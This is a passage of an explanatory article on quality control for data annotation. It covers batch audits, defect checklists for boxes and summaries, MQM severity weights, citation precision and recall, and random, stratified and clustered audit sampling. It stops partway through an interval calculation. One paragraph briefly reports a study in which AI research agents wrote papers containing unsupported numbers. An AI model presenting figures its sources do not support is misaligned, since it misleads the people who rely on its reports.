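# Quality control for crowdsourced and contracted data annotation: audit samples, acceptance thresholds, re-work and defect categories

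## How annotation work is organised and checked

Data annotation means labelling raw material such as images, recordings and text, or writing new text to order, so that developers can use the result to train or test an AI system. A label may be a class ("spam" or "not spam"), a box around a pedestrian, or a mask over the pixels that show a tumour in a scan. Written work includes summaries, questions and answers, and exemplary replies to the requests a chatbot receives. The people who do this work are called annotators, even when they only write, and they also rate what AI models produce. Quality control covers the steps the buyer (the organisation that ordered the data) takes to decide whether a delivery is good enough to use.

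Crowd workers take small tasks on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, often without any contact with the buyer. Annotation companies hire and manage their own workers and deliver finished data under contract. Harder material requires experts such as physicians, lawyers or linguists. Language technology research has shifted from crowd workers towards experts. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Annotates in NLP?* that crowd workers did 47% of the annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 and 25% in papers from 2022 to 2025, while the share of tasks with highly expert annotators rose from 19% to 37%.

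Professionals also do some of the annotation work in the commercial market. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on these workers, describes a project in which several hundred people invented requests that a user might put to a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what makes an answer ideal. A task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who take such jobs include laid-off office professionals, underemployed writers and recent holders of advanced degrees.

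The buyer has no existing set of correct labels to check the work against. Computer code is a partial exception, since running a program shows whether it works, but as 凤凰网 points out, no objective test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. Checking therefore means repeating much of the work, which is slow. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a label review of a well-known collection of scanned documents that took seven annotators about two years. They found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Few buyers can carry out a review on that scale, so they inspect part of each delivery and infer the quality of the rest.

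### One batch through the cycle

An item is one unit of work that can be right or wrong, such as a sentence, an image or a written answer. A batch is a set of items that the annotators deliver together and the buyer accepts or rejects together. An inspector is a person or a model that judges finished annotations as correct or defective. The error rate is the share of items in a batch that are defective. Nobody knows the true rate unless someone inspects every item without a mistake, so the buyer works with the rate observed in a sample. An inspector who looks at 200 items and finds 14 defective ones has observed an error rate of 14/200, or 7%.

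The error rate depends on what counts as one item. If 100 street images have ten boxes each and 20 boxes are wrong, the error rate by box is 2%. The error rate by image is 20% if each wrong box is in a different image, but 4% if the wrong boxes are grouped five to an image. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise counting whole images, and at least whole sentences in text, because the usual sampling formulas assume that errors occur independently. Errors in boxes in the same image, or in marked phrases in the same sentence, often occur together.

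*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends, based on its literature review, annotating data in batches and checking each batch before starting the next. An older approach was to collect all the data, write the rules, annotate everything and check at the end. If a carmaker wants a box around every pedestrian in 50,000 street images, working in batches of 2,000 allows a misunderstanding to be corrected after the first batch, before it affects the rest.

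The carmaker starts with an annotation scheme, which lists the permitted labels, and guidelines, which explain when each label applies. For example, the guidelines cover whether a person on a scooter or a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian. Guidelines for a crowd task often fit on the screen beside the image, while those for a complicated project run to many pages.

Next, a small team pilots the guidelines on a few images, preferably difficult ones, because changing a rule late in the project can force people to redo finished work. Project managers or experts usually go first, but the annotators who will do the real job also need to take part, because experts tend to fill gaps in the guidelines with knowledge that others lack. The pilot also helps estimate the cost. At two minutes an image, the whole order would take roughly 1,670 hours.

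The annotators then label the first batch. If an annotation company holds the contract, its own reviewers carry out an internal review, checking the images and correcting errors. After delivery, the buyer carries out an external audit. An inspector draws an audit sample from the batch, checks each image against the guidelines, and compares the number of defects with a limit both sides agreed beforehand.

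The second check is useful because review by colleagues misses many errors. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, had experts record how the datasets in 100 conference submissions were built, and had a second expert correct each record. When the team rechecked 100 of the resulting annotations alongside a language model's output, 26% were still wrong. The figure is rough because the sample was small, and the categories were fiddly, but the reviewers were specialists who knew that their job was to find mistakes.

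If a batch passes, the next one starts. A failed batch goes to re-work, where the original annotators may correct it or more experienced ones may take over. The buyer may also rewrite an unclear rule, retrain the team, or drop annotators whose work keeps failing. When a rule changes, for example to count scooter riders as pedestrians, every batch that passed under the old rule needs at least a second look. Once the process is stable, batches can be larger and the buyer can inspect a smaller share of the work.

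Annotation sometimes needs several rounds of checking. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes four rounds in which annotators checked one another's work on a test set that a language model had extracted from research papers. The share of examples they identified as mislabelled fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. This drop is encouraging, but the figures exclude any errors that all the checkers missed.

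Little of this works if the findings never reach the annotators. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes that work on automated driving. A missing feedback loop was among the 18 recurring problems they identified. A quality expert at an annotation supplier told them that "teams cannot adjust their approach during annotation, and mistakes get repeated." Other interviewees blamed ambiguous instructions, or annotators not knowing what the labels were for. The researchers set aside any problem that came up three times or fewer, so the list is a fair guide to the problems practitioners often meet, but it doesn't measure how many labels each one spoils.

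### Labels and written work

Labels and text go through the same cycle, but some of the checks differ. When two annotators label the same image independently, the buyer can measure how much they agree beyond chance. When three annotators have labelled an item, a majority vote or an expert can settle the final label.

Klie and colleagues treat agreement and voting as tools for labelling that usually do not work for text production. Two good summaries of one article may hardly share a sentence, and three different essays give no majority answer to choose. An inspector can still judge whether a text is good enough, provided that somebody has written down what "good enough" means. This is one use for the long lists of criteria that Mercor's professionals draw up.

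A second worker can also check part of the written work by labelling it. For example, one worker writes a pair of sentences in which the second contradicts the first. Another worker sees only the pair and says whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the answer is anything but "contradicts", the item needs attention. The same method works for questions and answers. A second person picks the answer that best fits the question, and the item needs attention if that choice differs from the writer's. A mismatch doesn't show which person was wrong, and the check doesn't detect clumsy style or a false fact that both accepted.

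### Random and systematic errors

A tired annotator who clicks "van" instead of "truck" makes a random error, which follows no pattern and which another annotator would probably not have made. Systematic errors follow a pattern because the guidelines are unclear or everyone on the team has learned the same wrong rule.

A majority vote reduces errors that annotators make independently, but not errors they all share. If three annotators answer a yes-or-no question and each is independently wrong on 10% of items, the majority is wrong only when at least two are wrong on the same item. This happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so tripling the labour cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if scooter riders appear in 10% of the images and every annotator leaves them out because the guidelines don't say to include them, the majority is wrong on those images however many people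 vote. Adding a sentence about scooter riders to the guidelines would help more than adding annotators.

Many errors in real datasets are systematic. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* traces the wrong labels in the scanned-document collection to tags that non-specialists applied after the fact to papers indexed for litigation. In the test set that went through four rounds of checking, the most common error was confusing whether higher or lower values are better, such as treating high perplexity as good when researchers want it low. A buyer who only counts defects would miss these patterns. Fourteen instances of one misread rule give the same 7% defect rate as fourteen unrelated slips, but unrelated slips only need correcting, whereas a misread rule needs to be improved and all earlier work searched for the same error.

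An annotation process can be reliable without being valid. It is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, whether by the same people or by different ones. It is valid if the labels capture what the buyer meant by them. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to mark a comment as hateful whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Ten annotators would agree almost perfectly, this month and next. But they would miss every hateful comment that avoids the listed words and wrongly flag every news report that quotes one.

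Reliability can be measured by having people annotate the same items again, but Klie and colleagues call it necessary, not sufficient, for validity, which cannot be measured directly. An audit against the guidelines does not catch flaws in the guidelines themselves, so an inspector who applies the word-list rule would pass the whole batch. Disagreement does not always mean that an annotator made a mistake. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, notes that annotators may disagree a great deal in good data if the purpose was to record their differing views.

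### How much checking dataset makers report

The fullest count of what dataset makers do comes from the same work by Klie and colleagues, though it now describes past practice. They reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, all published in leading language technology conferences and journals and listed on Papers With Code by November 2022. Of these, 277 reported no human annotation. Of the other 314, 16 used people only to validate program-generated data, and 298 had people label text (161 papers), write it (81) or do both (56). The percentages below refer to these roughly 300 papers, not all 591.

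| Practice reported | Share of papers with human annotation |
|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 52% |
| A validation step after annotation | 41% |
| A pilot study | 22% |
| Work in repeated cycles | 22% |
| Correction of faulty annotations | 22% |
| Training for annotators | 18% |
| An error rate | 18% |
| Control questions with known answers | 9% |

The survey also graded each paper's overall quality management, rating about 25% excellent, 45% sufficient and 30% subpar. Subpar papers reported no inspection, agreement figure, error rate or other check, and at most combined several annotators' labels. Among papers that gave an error rate, the median was 6%. Most of these rates came from a subset of the data, typically about 200 items, and no paper justified its sample size.

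The first author alone coded all the papers. He read them several times, but there is no second reader's coding to compare with his. The authors admit that the line between "excellent" and "sufficient" is fluid, though the boundary of "subpar" is firmer. The survey also records only what papers mention, so a team that ran a pilot but thought it too obvious to report counts as having run none, which lowers the figures. The choice of popular datasets from leading venues probably raises them, since these are likely to be better than average. The survey includes almost no industrial data, which is what most buyers of annotation work with.

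Later counts, some of them larger, measure different things. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-coded test set, the model matched the agreed answers close to 80% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with reported annotator training rose from 13% to 21%, and the share with guidelines complete enough to repeat the work rose from 20% to 40%. The share with filtering or other control after collection fell from 28% to 24%, but human readers agreed so poorly on what belonged in that category that the fall may mean nothing. The coding scheme has no entry for an error rate or a separate validation step, so the study cannot update the older figures of 18% and 41%.

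Narrower surveys suggest that papers still often fail to report quality control. *BenchMarker* (2026) examined 39 papers from 2013 to 2025 that released multiple-choice tests for AI models and found that 23% reported no quality control. In some of these, the questions came from human exams and were assumed to be sound. *Web(er) of Hate* found that about half of the hate-speech datasets it surveyed did not clearly describe their quality assurance, and that only ten used outside experts to validate part of the annotations.

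## Deciding what counts as a defect

A defect is a departure from the written guidelines that counts against an item in an audit. Guidelines tell annotators how to do the work, but inspectors need a checklist of questions with clear answers. Two inspectors may disagree about what "tight" means in "Draw a tight box around every pedestrian", but they have much less room to disagree if the checklist asks "Does every edge of the box lie within five pixels of the person's outline?" The checklist also has to settle borderline cases, such as how much of a person must be visible behind a parked car before a missing box counts as a defect.

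Asking inspectors to mark where each defect is and explain it helps more than longer guidelines, which don't solve the problem. An inspector who can't point to a fault or repair it may simply dislike the style. A perception expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand what to do. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts highlighted the faulty words in long answers and justified their choices, with web references where applicable. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), a check of translated test data for AI models, also asked annotators for a corrected version with as few changes as possible.

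Before the first audit, two inspectors should try the checklist on the same items and rewrite any question they answer differently. For *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024), four annotators practised on 35 summaries. After the first 15, the researchers met each annotator and revised the guidelines, mainly the definition of an omission.

### Boxes, masks and classes

Four kinds of defect cover most fixed labels on images.

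| Defect | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | An object that the guidelines cover has no box or mask | No box around a half-hidden pedestrian |
| False object | A box or mask contains no object that the guidelines cover | A box around a reflection in a shop window |
| Wrong class | The box fits an object but has the wrong label | A van with the label "truck" |
| Bad boundary | The label is right but the outline is outside the tolerance | A box that cuts off a pedestrian's feet |

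If the annotator chooses one class for the whole item, such as "spam", only the wrong-class test applies. Some schemes also ask for attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is partly hidden, and these schemes need a separate test for missing attributes.

The inspector has to pair each box with an object before applying the tests. Suppose a pedestrian fills 40 × 100 pixels, and the annotator's box is the right size but 30 pixels too far to the right. One inspector records a bad boundary, while another records two defects, a missed object (the pedestrian) and a false object (the box). The usual solution is to calculate intersection over union, the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box divided by the total area they cover. Here it is 1,000/7,000, or 14%. If the checklist requires a ratio of at least 50% to pair a box with an object, both inspectors will record the two defects.

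A tolerance in pixels is much looser for small objects than for large ones. The same perception expert said that some clients insist on a 10-pixel margin. If a box extends 10 pixels too far on every side of the 40 × 100 pedestrian, the ratio is 56%. The same error around a car of 400 × 300 pixels gives 89%. The direction of the error also matters. An expert at a carmaker warned against boxes that are too small, because underestimating an obstacle's size causes problems in collision avoidance. A buyer might therefore allow a box to extend 10 pixels beyond an object's edge but to cut off only 3 pixels of the object.

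### Summaries and written answers

Written work has no outline to measure, so tests for defects take more thought to design. *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that had a nearly complete checklist. The project produced about 7,000 Chinese summaries, each answering a real search query from five web pages and citing those pages sentence by sentence. The team had 27 annotators, 7 inspectors and 1 senior inspector, all with a month's training.

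The annotators first highlighted the useful information in the pages, and language models turned the highlights into draft summaries. An annotator then chose a draft and worked through it in a fixed order:

1. Delete unimportant or redundant content.
2. Find the sentences that need evidence, compare them with all the pages, and cite every page that supports them.
3. Correct anything that the pages do not support.
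4. Check that all the highlighted information appears, and add what is missing.
5. Reread the whole summary and improve its coherence.

Annotators edited the drafts substantially, changing about 74 characters of the chosen draft, while the finished summaries average 167 characters. The seven inspectors reviewed all the highlights and finished summaries, and the senior inspector checked a random selection of those that passed. Work below standard went back to the annotators, and the inspectors then reviewed it again.

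The appendix to *WebCiteS* gives the editing steps but no list of defects for the inspectors. However, each step implies a defect, and inspectors can use the resulting list once each defect has a test.

A summary is incomplete if it leaves out information that the guidelines require. Inspectors can test this by looking for each highlight in the summary. Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) had no such rule in *WebCPM*, an older project. They asked 23 annotators to write long answers with "rich content", so each inspector had to decide how much content was enough. The eight inspectors did tell annotators which requirement an answer had failed, and sent some answers back several times. Earlier checks of the search records and the collected evidence had removed 25% of the work.

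A sentence is redundant if it follows entirely from what the summary has already stated. Deng and colleagues' software uses a narrower definition, treating two claims as duplicates only if each follows from the other. The checklist also needs an exception for introductory sentences, because the *WebCiteS* annotators were free to open with a sentence that announces the content, and a strict inspector would call that redundant.

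Incoherence is the hardest defect to define. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for people who assess translations, defines coherence as "an associative structure that is logical" within a language and culture, which doesn't help an inspector judge summaries. A more practical test is to count a defect only if the inspector can name the words that don't fit together, such as two sentences that contradict each other, a "therefore" with no reason before it, or a "they" that could refer to two groups.

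### Wrong citation or no support

A sentence can fail a citation check for two reasons. If another of the supplied pages supports the claim, the annotator has made a citation error, and changing the page number fixes it. If none of the pages supports the claim, the sentence has a groundedness error, and someone must rewrite or delete it. The inspector therefore checks the cited pages first and, if they don't support the whole sentence, searches the others.

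Deng and colleagues measured both unsupported claims and citation errors in summaries written by AI models. For GPT-4, then a leading model, 76% of sentences had full support from the pages they cited, and 81% from any of the five source pages. The difference comes from citation errors. For ChatGLM2-6B, a small model without extra training for the task, the figures were 10% and 73%. A buyer who saw only the 10% would conclude that the model had made up nearly everything, although most of its sentences only needed different citations.

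Sentences that the cited page only partly supports need their own rule. *AtomCite* (2026) tested an automatic checker that found 97–99% of the citation errors that human auditors had confirmed, and all the errors it missed were claims with partial support. The safest approach is to split a sentence into separate claims and check each one. If the cited page supports one claim and an uncited page supports the other, a citation is missing. If no page supports the other claim, the sentence has a groundedness error.

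A number can also appear in the source without supporting the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 unsupported numbers. Six appeared nowhere in the agents' files, and the other 47 were real numbers that belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or statistic. An inspector who only searched for the figure would have passed those 47, and a new citation would not make such a claim true.

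Deng and colleagues also give two formulas for the citations in a sentence. If C is the set of pages the sentence cites and R is the set of supplied pages that support it fully or partly, then:

- citation precision = |C ∩ R| / |C|
- citation recall = |C ∩ R| / |R|

The vertical bars mean "number of pages in", and C ∩ R contains the pages in both sets. Suppose a sentence cites pages 1 and 3, but pages 1, 2 and 4 support it. Precision is 1/2, because one of the two citations is right, and recall is 1/3, because the sentence cites one of the three supporting pages. A summary's score is the average over the sentences that need citations. A sentence without a citation uses the citations of the next sentence that has them, so annotators can cite once after several sentences from the same page.

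Because partial support counts, a sentence can score 100% on both precision and recall even if one of its claims is unsupported. For example, it might make two claims and cite the one page that supports the first, when no page supports the second. The scores only measure how well the citations were chosen, so an audit also needs the groundedness test. Neither the scores nor the test can show that a claim is true, because the pages may be wrong.

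### Severity weights

A missed pedestrian matters more than a box that is slightly too wide, but a simple count treats them as equal. Translators have a well-developed system of weights called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the current version. It has seven main types of error. One of them is accuracy, which covers mistranslations, omissions and additions. The evaluator gives each error a type and one of four severity levels:

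| Severity | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on understanding or use | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | 25 |

In many systems, one critical error fails the whole text. Buyers can also give some types of error more weight than others. The penalty for a group of errors is the number of errors multiplied by their severity points and type weight. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a scoring guide, gives an example with ten minor errors (1 severity point each, type weight 1) and two major errors (5 severity points each, type weight 2). The total is 10 × 1 × 1 + 2 × 5 × 2 = 30 points, 20 of them from the two major errors.

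The points are a convention, and people who use MQM often change them. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of machine translation, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. The researchers gave minor punctuation errors 0.1 points and dropped the critical level because they expected evaluators to disagree about whether an error was major or critical. *LQM* (2026) still uses 1, 5 and 25. A buyer of annotation has to decide what counts as a major defect for the intended use, and should do so before seeing the first batch.

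### How the score can change the verdict

Suppose an annotator has to answer the question "How do I store fresh basil?" from three invented sources. According to source 1, cold blackens basil leaves, so basil should stay out of the fridge. Source 2 recommends standing the stems in a glass of water, where they keep for about a week. Source 3 recommends freezing chopped leaves in oil for longer storage. The guidelines require all three pieces of advice. An inspector marks up the summary like this:

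| Summary | Defect | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep fresh basil out of the fridge, because cold blackens the leaves (source 2)." | Citation error: the support is in source 1 | 1 |
| "For the same reason, stand the stems in a glass of water (source 2)." | Incoherence: cold is no reason to use water | 1 |
| "Basil should not be refrigerated (source 1)." | Redundancy: the first sentence already covers this | 1 |
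| "It will then stay fresh for a month (source 2)." | Groundedness error: source 2 gives a week | 5 |
| (no mention of freezing) | Incompleteness | 1 |

The summary has five defects, totaling 9 points. It belongs to batch A, which contains 20 summaries. One other summary in that batch has three minor defects, and the remaining 18 are clean. Batch B also has 20 summaries, of which five have one major defect each and 15 are clean.

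| Score | Batch A | Batch B | Better batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per summary | 8/20 = 0.40 | 5/20 = 0.25 | B |
| Share of defective summaries | 2/20 = 10% | 5/20 = 25% | A |
| Severity points per summary | 12/20 = 0.60 | 25/20 = 1.25 | A |

The buyer rejects A and accepts B if the contract allows at most 0.3 defects per summary, but does the reverse if it allows at most 15% defective summaries. The result can also depend on the weight w given to a major defect. A has 7 + w points and B has 5w, so B is better when w is below 1.75 and A when it is above.

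The right score depends on what happens to the defects. Defects per item is a rough guide to the work of correcting them. The share of defective items is more useful if one fault makes an item unusable, and it also suits sampling rules that treat every item as good or defective. A buyer who wants to use such a rule without rejecting summaries over minor faults can call an item defective only if it has at least five points. Batch A then has one defective summary and batch B still has five.

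MQM usually divides the points by the length of the text. If the summaries average 40 words, each batch has 800 words, so A has 15 points per thousand words and B has about 31. Lommel and colleagues give the example of a buyer of legal translation who accepts up to 5 points per thousand words, and a buyer of technical help texts who accepts up to 28. Batch A would pass only the technical standard, and B would fail both. But readers' tolerance for errors doesn't grow in proportion to length. One large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that a single major mistranslation is enough to fail a one-page sample, but that a seven-page sample should fail at three or four rather than seven.

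### When every criterion must pass

Some projects avoid weights and accept an item only if it meets every criterion on the checklist, so small failure rates add up. If there are seven criteria and 98% of items pass each one independently, the share that passes all seven is 0.98⁷ = 0.868, or about 87%. An eighth such criterion would reduce it to 85%. Pass rates from checklists of different lengths are therefore not comparable. Each added criterion also gives inspectors another chance to fail a good item by mistake.

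The calculation assumes that failing one criterion doesn't make an item more likely to fail another. If the failures always fell on different items, 86% of items would pass, and if they always fell on the same items, 98% would. An audit in *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true rate can be close to the upper end. The dataset contains 3,014 short steps from first-person videos, such as someone loading a washing machine. For each step, annotators recorded the person's immediate goal, its role in the larger task, and what the person did next. The clip had to stop just before the result became visible.

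Three experts who had not done the annotation checked 756 steps against seven criteria, including whether the clip stopped in time and whether each description was right. Pass rates for the individual criteria ranged from 96% to 100%. Multiplying them gives an expected overall pass rate of 83.5%, or about 125 defective steps. The experts found only 32, so 95.8% of the steps passed. Those 32 steps had 134 failures, an average of more than four each.

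The corrections suggest why. The researchers had to move the end of the clip in 30 of the 32 steps, and a clip that stops in the wrong place easily makes the descriptions wrong too. A buyer who counted the 134 failures as separate defects would think the work was much worse than it was. The researchers corrected the 32 defective steps they found, but if the 2,258 steps outside the audit had the same error rate, about 95 of them would still be defective.

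### From categories to causes

Counting defects by category also helps the buyer find out what went wrong. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHop*, had seven auditors review 1,078 machine-written questions about research papers. The auditors flagged 116, and the lead author removed 35 of these:

| Reason for removal | Questions | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the cited paper missing or garbled | 12 | The software that extracts the text |
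| Question hardly uses one of the papers it should rely on | 6 | The selection of papers |
| Question trivial or of low quality | 6 | The instructions for writing questions |
| Answer doesn't address the question | 6 | The check of answers against questions |
| Other | 5 | Each case separately |

The remedies are an interpretation, but the counts show that better question writing would not have solved the largest problem. Park and colleagues describe the extraction failures as roughly half of the removals, but their figures give 12 of 35, or 34%. Only one auditor saw each question and one person made the final decision, so another team might have sorted the questions differently.

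The interviews by Saeeda and colleagues offer similar clues for images. One interviewee's project used a class list from the United States that had no entry for trams, so even careful annotators couldn't label a tram correctly. Another interviewee described annotators who approved an automatic tool's labels because they trusted it too much. If the boxes fit the camera image but not the matching laser scan, the sensors may be out of alignment, and redrawing the boxes won't help for long. When annotators disagree about which pedestrians are "relevant", the guidelines may not define the word.

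Saeeda and colleagues sort their 18 problems into completeness, accuracy and consistency, but the list mixes defects with their causes. Under accuracy, for example, it includes both wrong classes, which are visible in the item, and insufficient guidance, which can cause them. The four practitioners who assessed the list found it useful, and one compared it to the catalogues of possible failures that safety engineers keep. They also wanted overlapping categories merged and suggested a table that combines the severity of each error with its probability. MQM avoids mixing defects with causes by recording each error's type, severity and root cause separately. An annotation buyer can do the same with three columns in the audit sheet, and leave the cause blank until someone has investigated it.

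### Where categories fail

Categories often overlap. In the basil summary, one inspector might call "for the same reason" incoherent, while another might call it an unsupported claim about why basil needs water. If the second inspector also rates it as major, the summary has 13 points instead of 9. A tie-break rule makes the results more consistent. In *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025), annotators who found several errors in the same words recorded only the most severe one. If the errors were equally severe, they recorded the one whose category came first in the list. *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020) classified an error as a wrong name or wrong data by what should have been in the text, regardless of what the writer had put there.

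Repeated errors need a rule as well. Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, penalises a repeated accuracy or terminology error only once per text. That is fair to a translator who misunderstood one term, but a reader still sees the wrong word every time.

A large "other" category means the list doesn't fit the work. In *AgentHop*, it holds five of the removed questions (14%), but each had a different problem, so a new category would not have helped. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) put only 18 of 949 faulty citations (2%) in "other". That figure overstates how well its categories fit, because the researchers had created many of the errors themselves, and errors made to fit a category are easy to classify. In a real audit, someone should read the "other" entries after each batch and look for recurring defects.

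Inspectors agree much more on whether something is wrong than on how to classify it. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), people examined cases where AI agents failed to reproduce published social science results. Two annotators judged 27 of the cases and agreed every time that there was a meaningful difference. They agreed on its severity in 67% of cases and on its source in only 48%, largely because one of them chose "unsure" more often. Annotators also don't always repeat their own judgments. When one annotator for *Beyond fabrication* relabelled 20 claims without seeing the earlier labels, 75% of the labels stayed the same. With only two options, traceable or not, the figure was 85%.

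These samples are small, but professional experience supports the same conclusion. Lommel and colleagues report that even trained linguists disagree about an error's category, severity and extent, which they attribute to the ambiguity of language rather than to poor training. It is therefore safer to base acceptance on whether an item is defective than on severity-weighted points, because inspectors often disagree about severity. The categories can then be used to find causes. If nobody will use them, the buyer can save money by dropping them. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) did this for translation, keeping only the location and severity of each error, and *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) names the missing categories as the method's main saving.

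Omissions cause a different problem, because there are no faulty words to highlight. Inspectors can also disagree about whether something is missing. In an example from *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023), a patient had reported dizziness and light-headedness, but the summary mentioned only light-headedness. Two annotators judged the fact missing, and a third marked it "partially" included.

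The evidence is mixed on whether people overlook missing information more often than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models often miss omissions in clinical notes, with even the best set-ups catching only 25–37%. In an experiment it cites, physicians reviewing notes with deliberate errors caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the wrong statements. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions. An inspector who reads only the summary has little chance of noticing what the annotator left out, so the checklist should require a comparison with the source. The audit form also needs a place to record omissions. *Error Span Annotation* added the word "missing" to the text for evaluators to highlight.

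## Drawing the audit sample and choosing its size

Once the checklist is ready, the buyer decides which items to inspect and how many. The buyer can estimate the batch's error rate from a sample only if the items are selected at random and each item's chance of selection is known. Inspecting the first 200 images doesn't meet this condition, and neither does asking an inspector to pick a few typical ones. The error rate in the first 200 images may differ from the rate in the rest, because annotators improve with practice and later get tired.

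### Making the draw

To draw the sample, the buyer starts with a complete list of the batch in a fixed order, such as by file number. Items missing from the list cannot be selected, so the audit gives no information about them. The buyer then enters a seed (a starting number) into a program that generates random numbers. The same seed, program and list always produce the same sample, so an annotation company that doubts the result can repeat the draw.

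The buyer should draw the sample after the annotators have finished. Annotators who know which items an inspector will see can take care over those and rush the rest. If the annotation company knows the random seed and the order of the list in advance, it can work out which items will be sampled.

Recording the random seed doesn't stop a buyer from trying several seeds and keeping the sample with the most convenient result. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing to use a seed that neither controls, such as the first lottery result after delivery. Inspectors also have to check every item in the sample, because swapping difficult items for easier ones usually makes the observed error rate too low.

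### Simple random, stratified and per-annotator samples

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, and the sample's error rate can be used directly as the estimate for the whole set. But small groups contribute few items. If 300 of the carmaker's 2,000 street images show night scenes, a sample of 200 will contain about 30 of them, too few to judge the annotation of night scenes separately.

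Stratified sampling divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws a sample from each. Suppose the buyer inspects 100 day images and finds 3 defective, then inspects 100 night images and finds 15 defective. Pooling them gives 18/200, or 9%, which is too high because night images make up half of the sample but only 15% of the batch. The correct estimate weights each group's rate by its share of the batch: 0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × 15% = 4.8%.

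A stratified sample can be less precise than a simple random one if it is badly divided among the groups. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of an AI model's answers to 8,000 exam questions, sorted by the model's stated confidence into groups of very different sizes. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when checks were proportional to group size. The best possible division, which requires knowing the results beforehand, achieved 2.41 points. By the usual formula, a simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Proportional division is therefore a sensible default, and sampling a group more heavily makes sense only when the buyer needs a separate figure for it.

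A per-annotator sample treats each annotator's work as a stratum. If 20 annotators label 100 images each, the buyer might inspect ten from each. An annotator who gets 40% of the images wrong adds only two percentage points to the batch's error rate, but has less than a 1% chance of showing no errors in the ten inspected images. For an annotator who gets 10% wrong, that chance is 33%, so the buyer has to combine findings from several batches to catch moderately careless annotators.

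Inspecting everything by two annotators would also take 200 checks, but the result would depend heavily on which two the draw happened to pick.

### Labels that fail together

Labels in the same image or sentence cause a similar problem, since their errors often occur together. Five wrong boxes in one crowded street provide less information than five in different streets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, describes the two extremes for exam questions about the same passage. The questions count as one observation if their results are always identical, and as separate observations if their results are unrelated.

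Most real data lies between the two. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision by the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies to groups of texts by the same person:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the average number of labels per image, and ρ (rho) is the share of total variation that lies between images rather than within them. The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect.

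In the earlier example, 100 images have ten boxes each, and the 20 wrong boxes are grouped five to an image. This gives a ρ of 0.43, so the design effect is 1 + 0.43 × 9 = 4.9. The 1,000 boxes give about as much precision as 1,000/4.9 = 204 independent boxes. The margin of error on the 2% error rate grows by a factor of √4.9, from about 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

Even a small ρ matters when groups are large. If the buyer inspects 100 images from each of two annotators and ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95. The 200 images give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 34.

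The correction works less well when there are few groups. In Anglin's simulation of 20 people with about 30 texts each, corrected intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 93.0% of the time. A further adjustment for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. Counting whole images as good or defective is simpler because the buyer doesn't have to estimate ρ for boxes, but images from the same video or labeled by the same annotator can still fail together.

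### From the observed rate to the true rate

Suppose a batch has N items, D of them defective, and an inspector checks n different items. The probability of finding exactly k defective ones is

P(k) = C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. In a batch of 1,000 with 50 defective items, a sample of 100 contains five on average. But the probability of two or fewer is 10.6%, so a buyer who sees two defects can't rule out an error rate of 5%.

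The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, contains every value of D that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. For two defects in 100 items from a batch of 1,000, the calculation has two steps:

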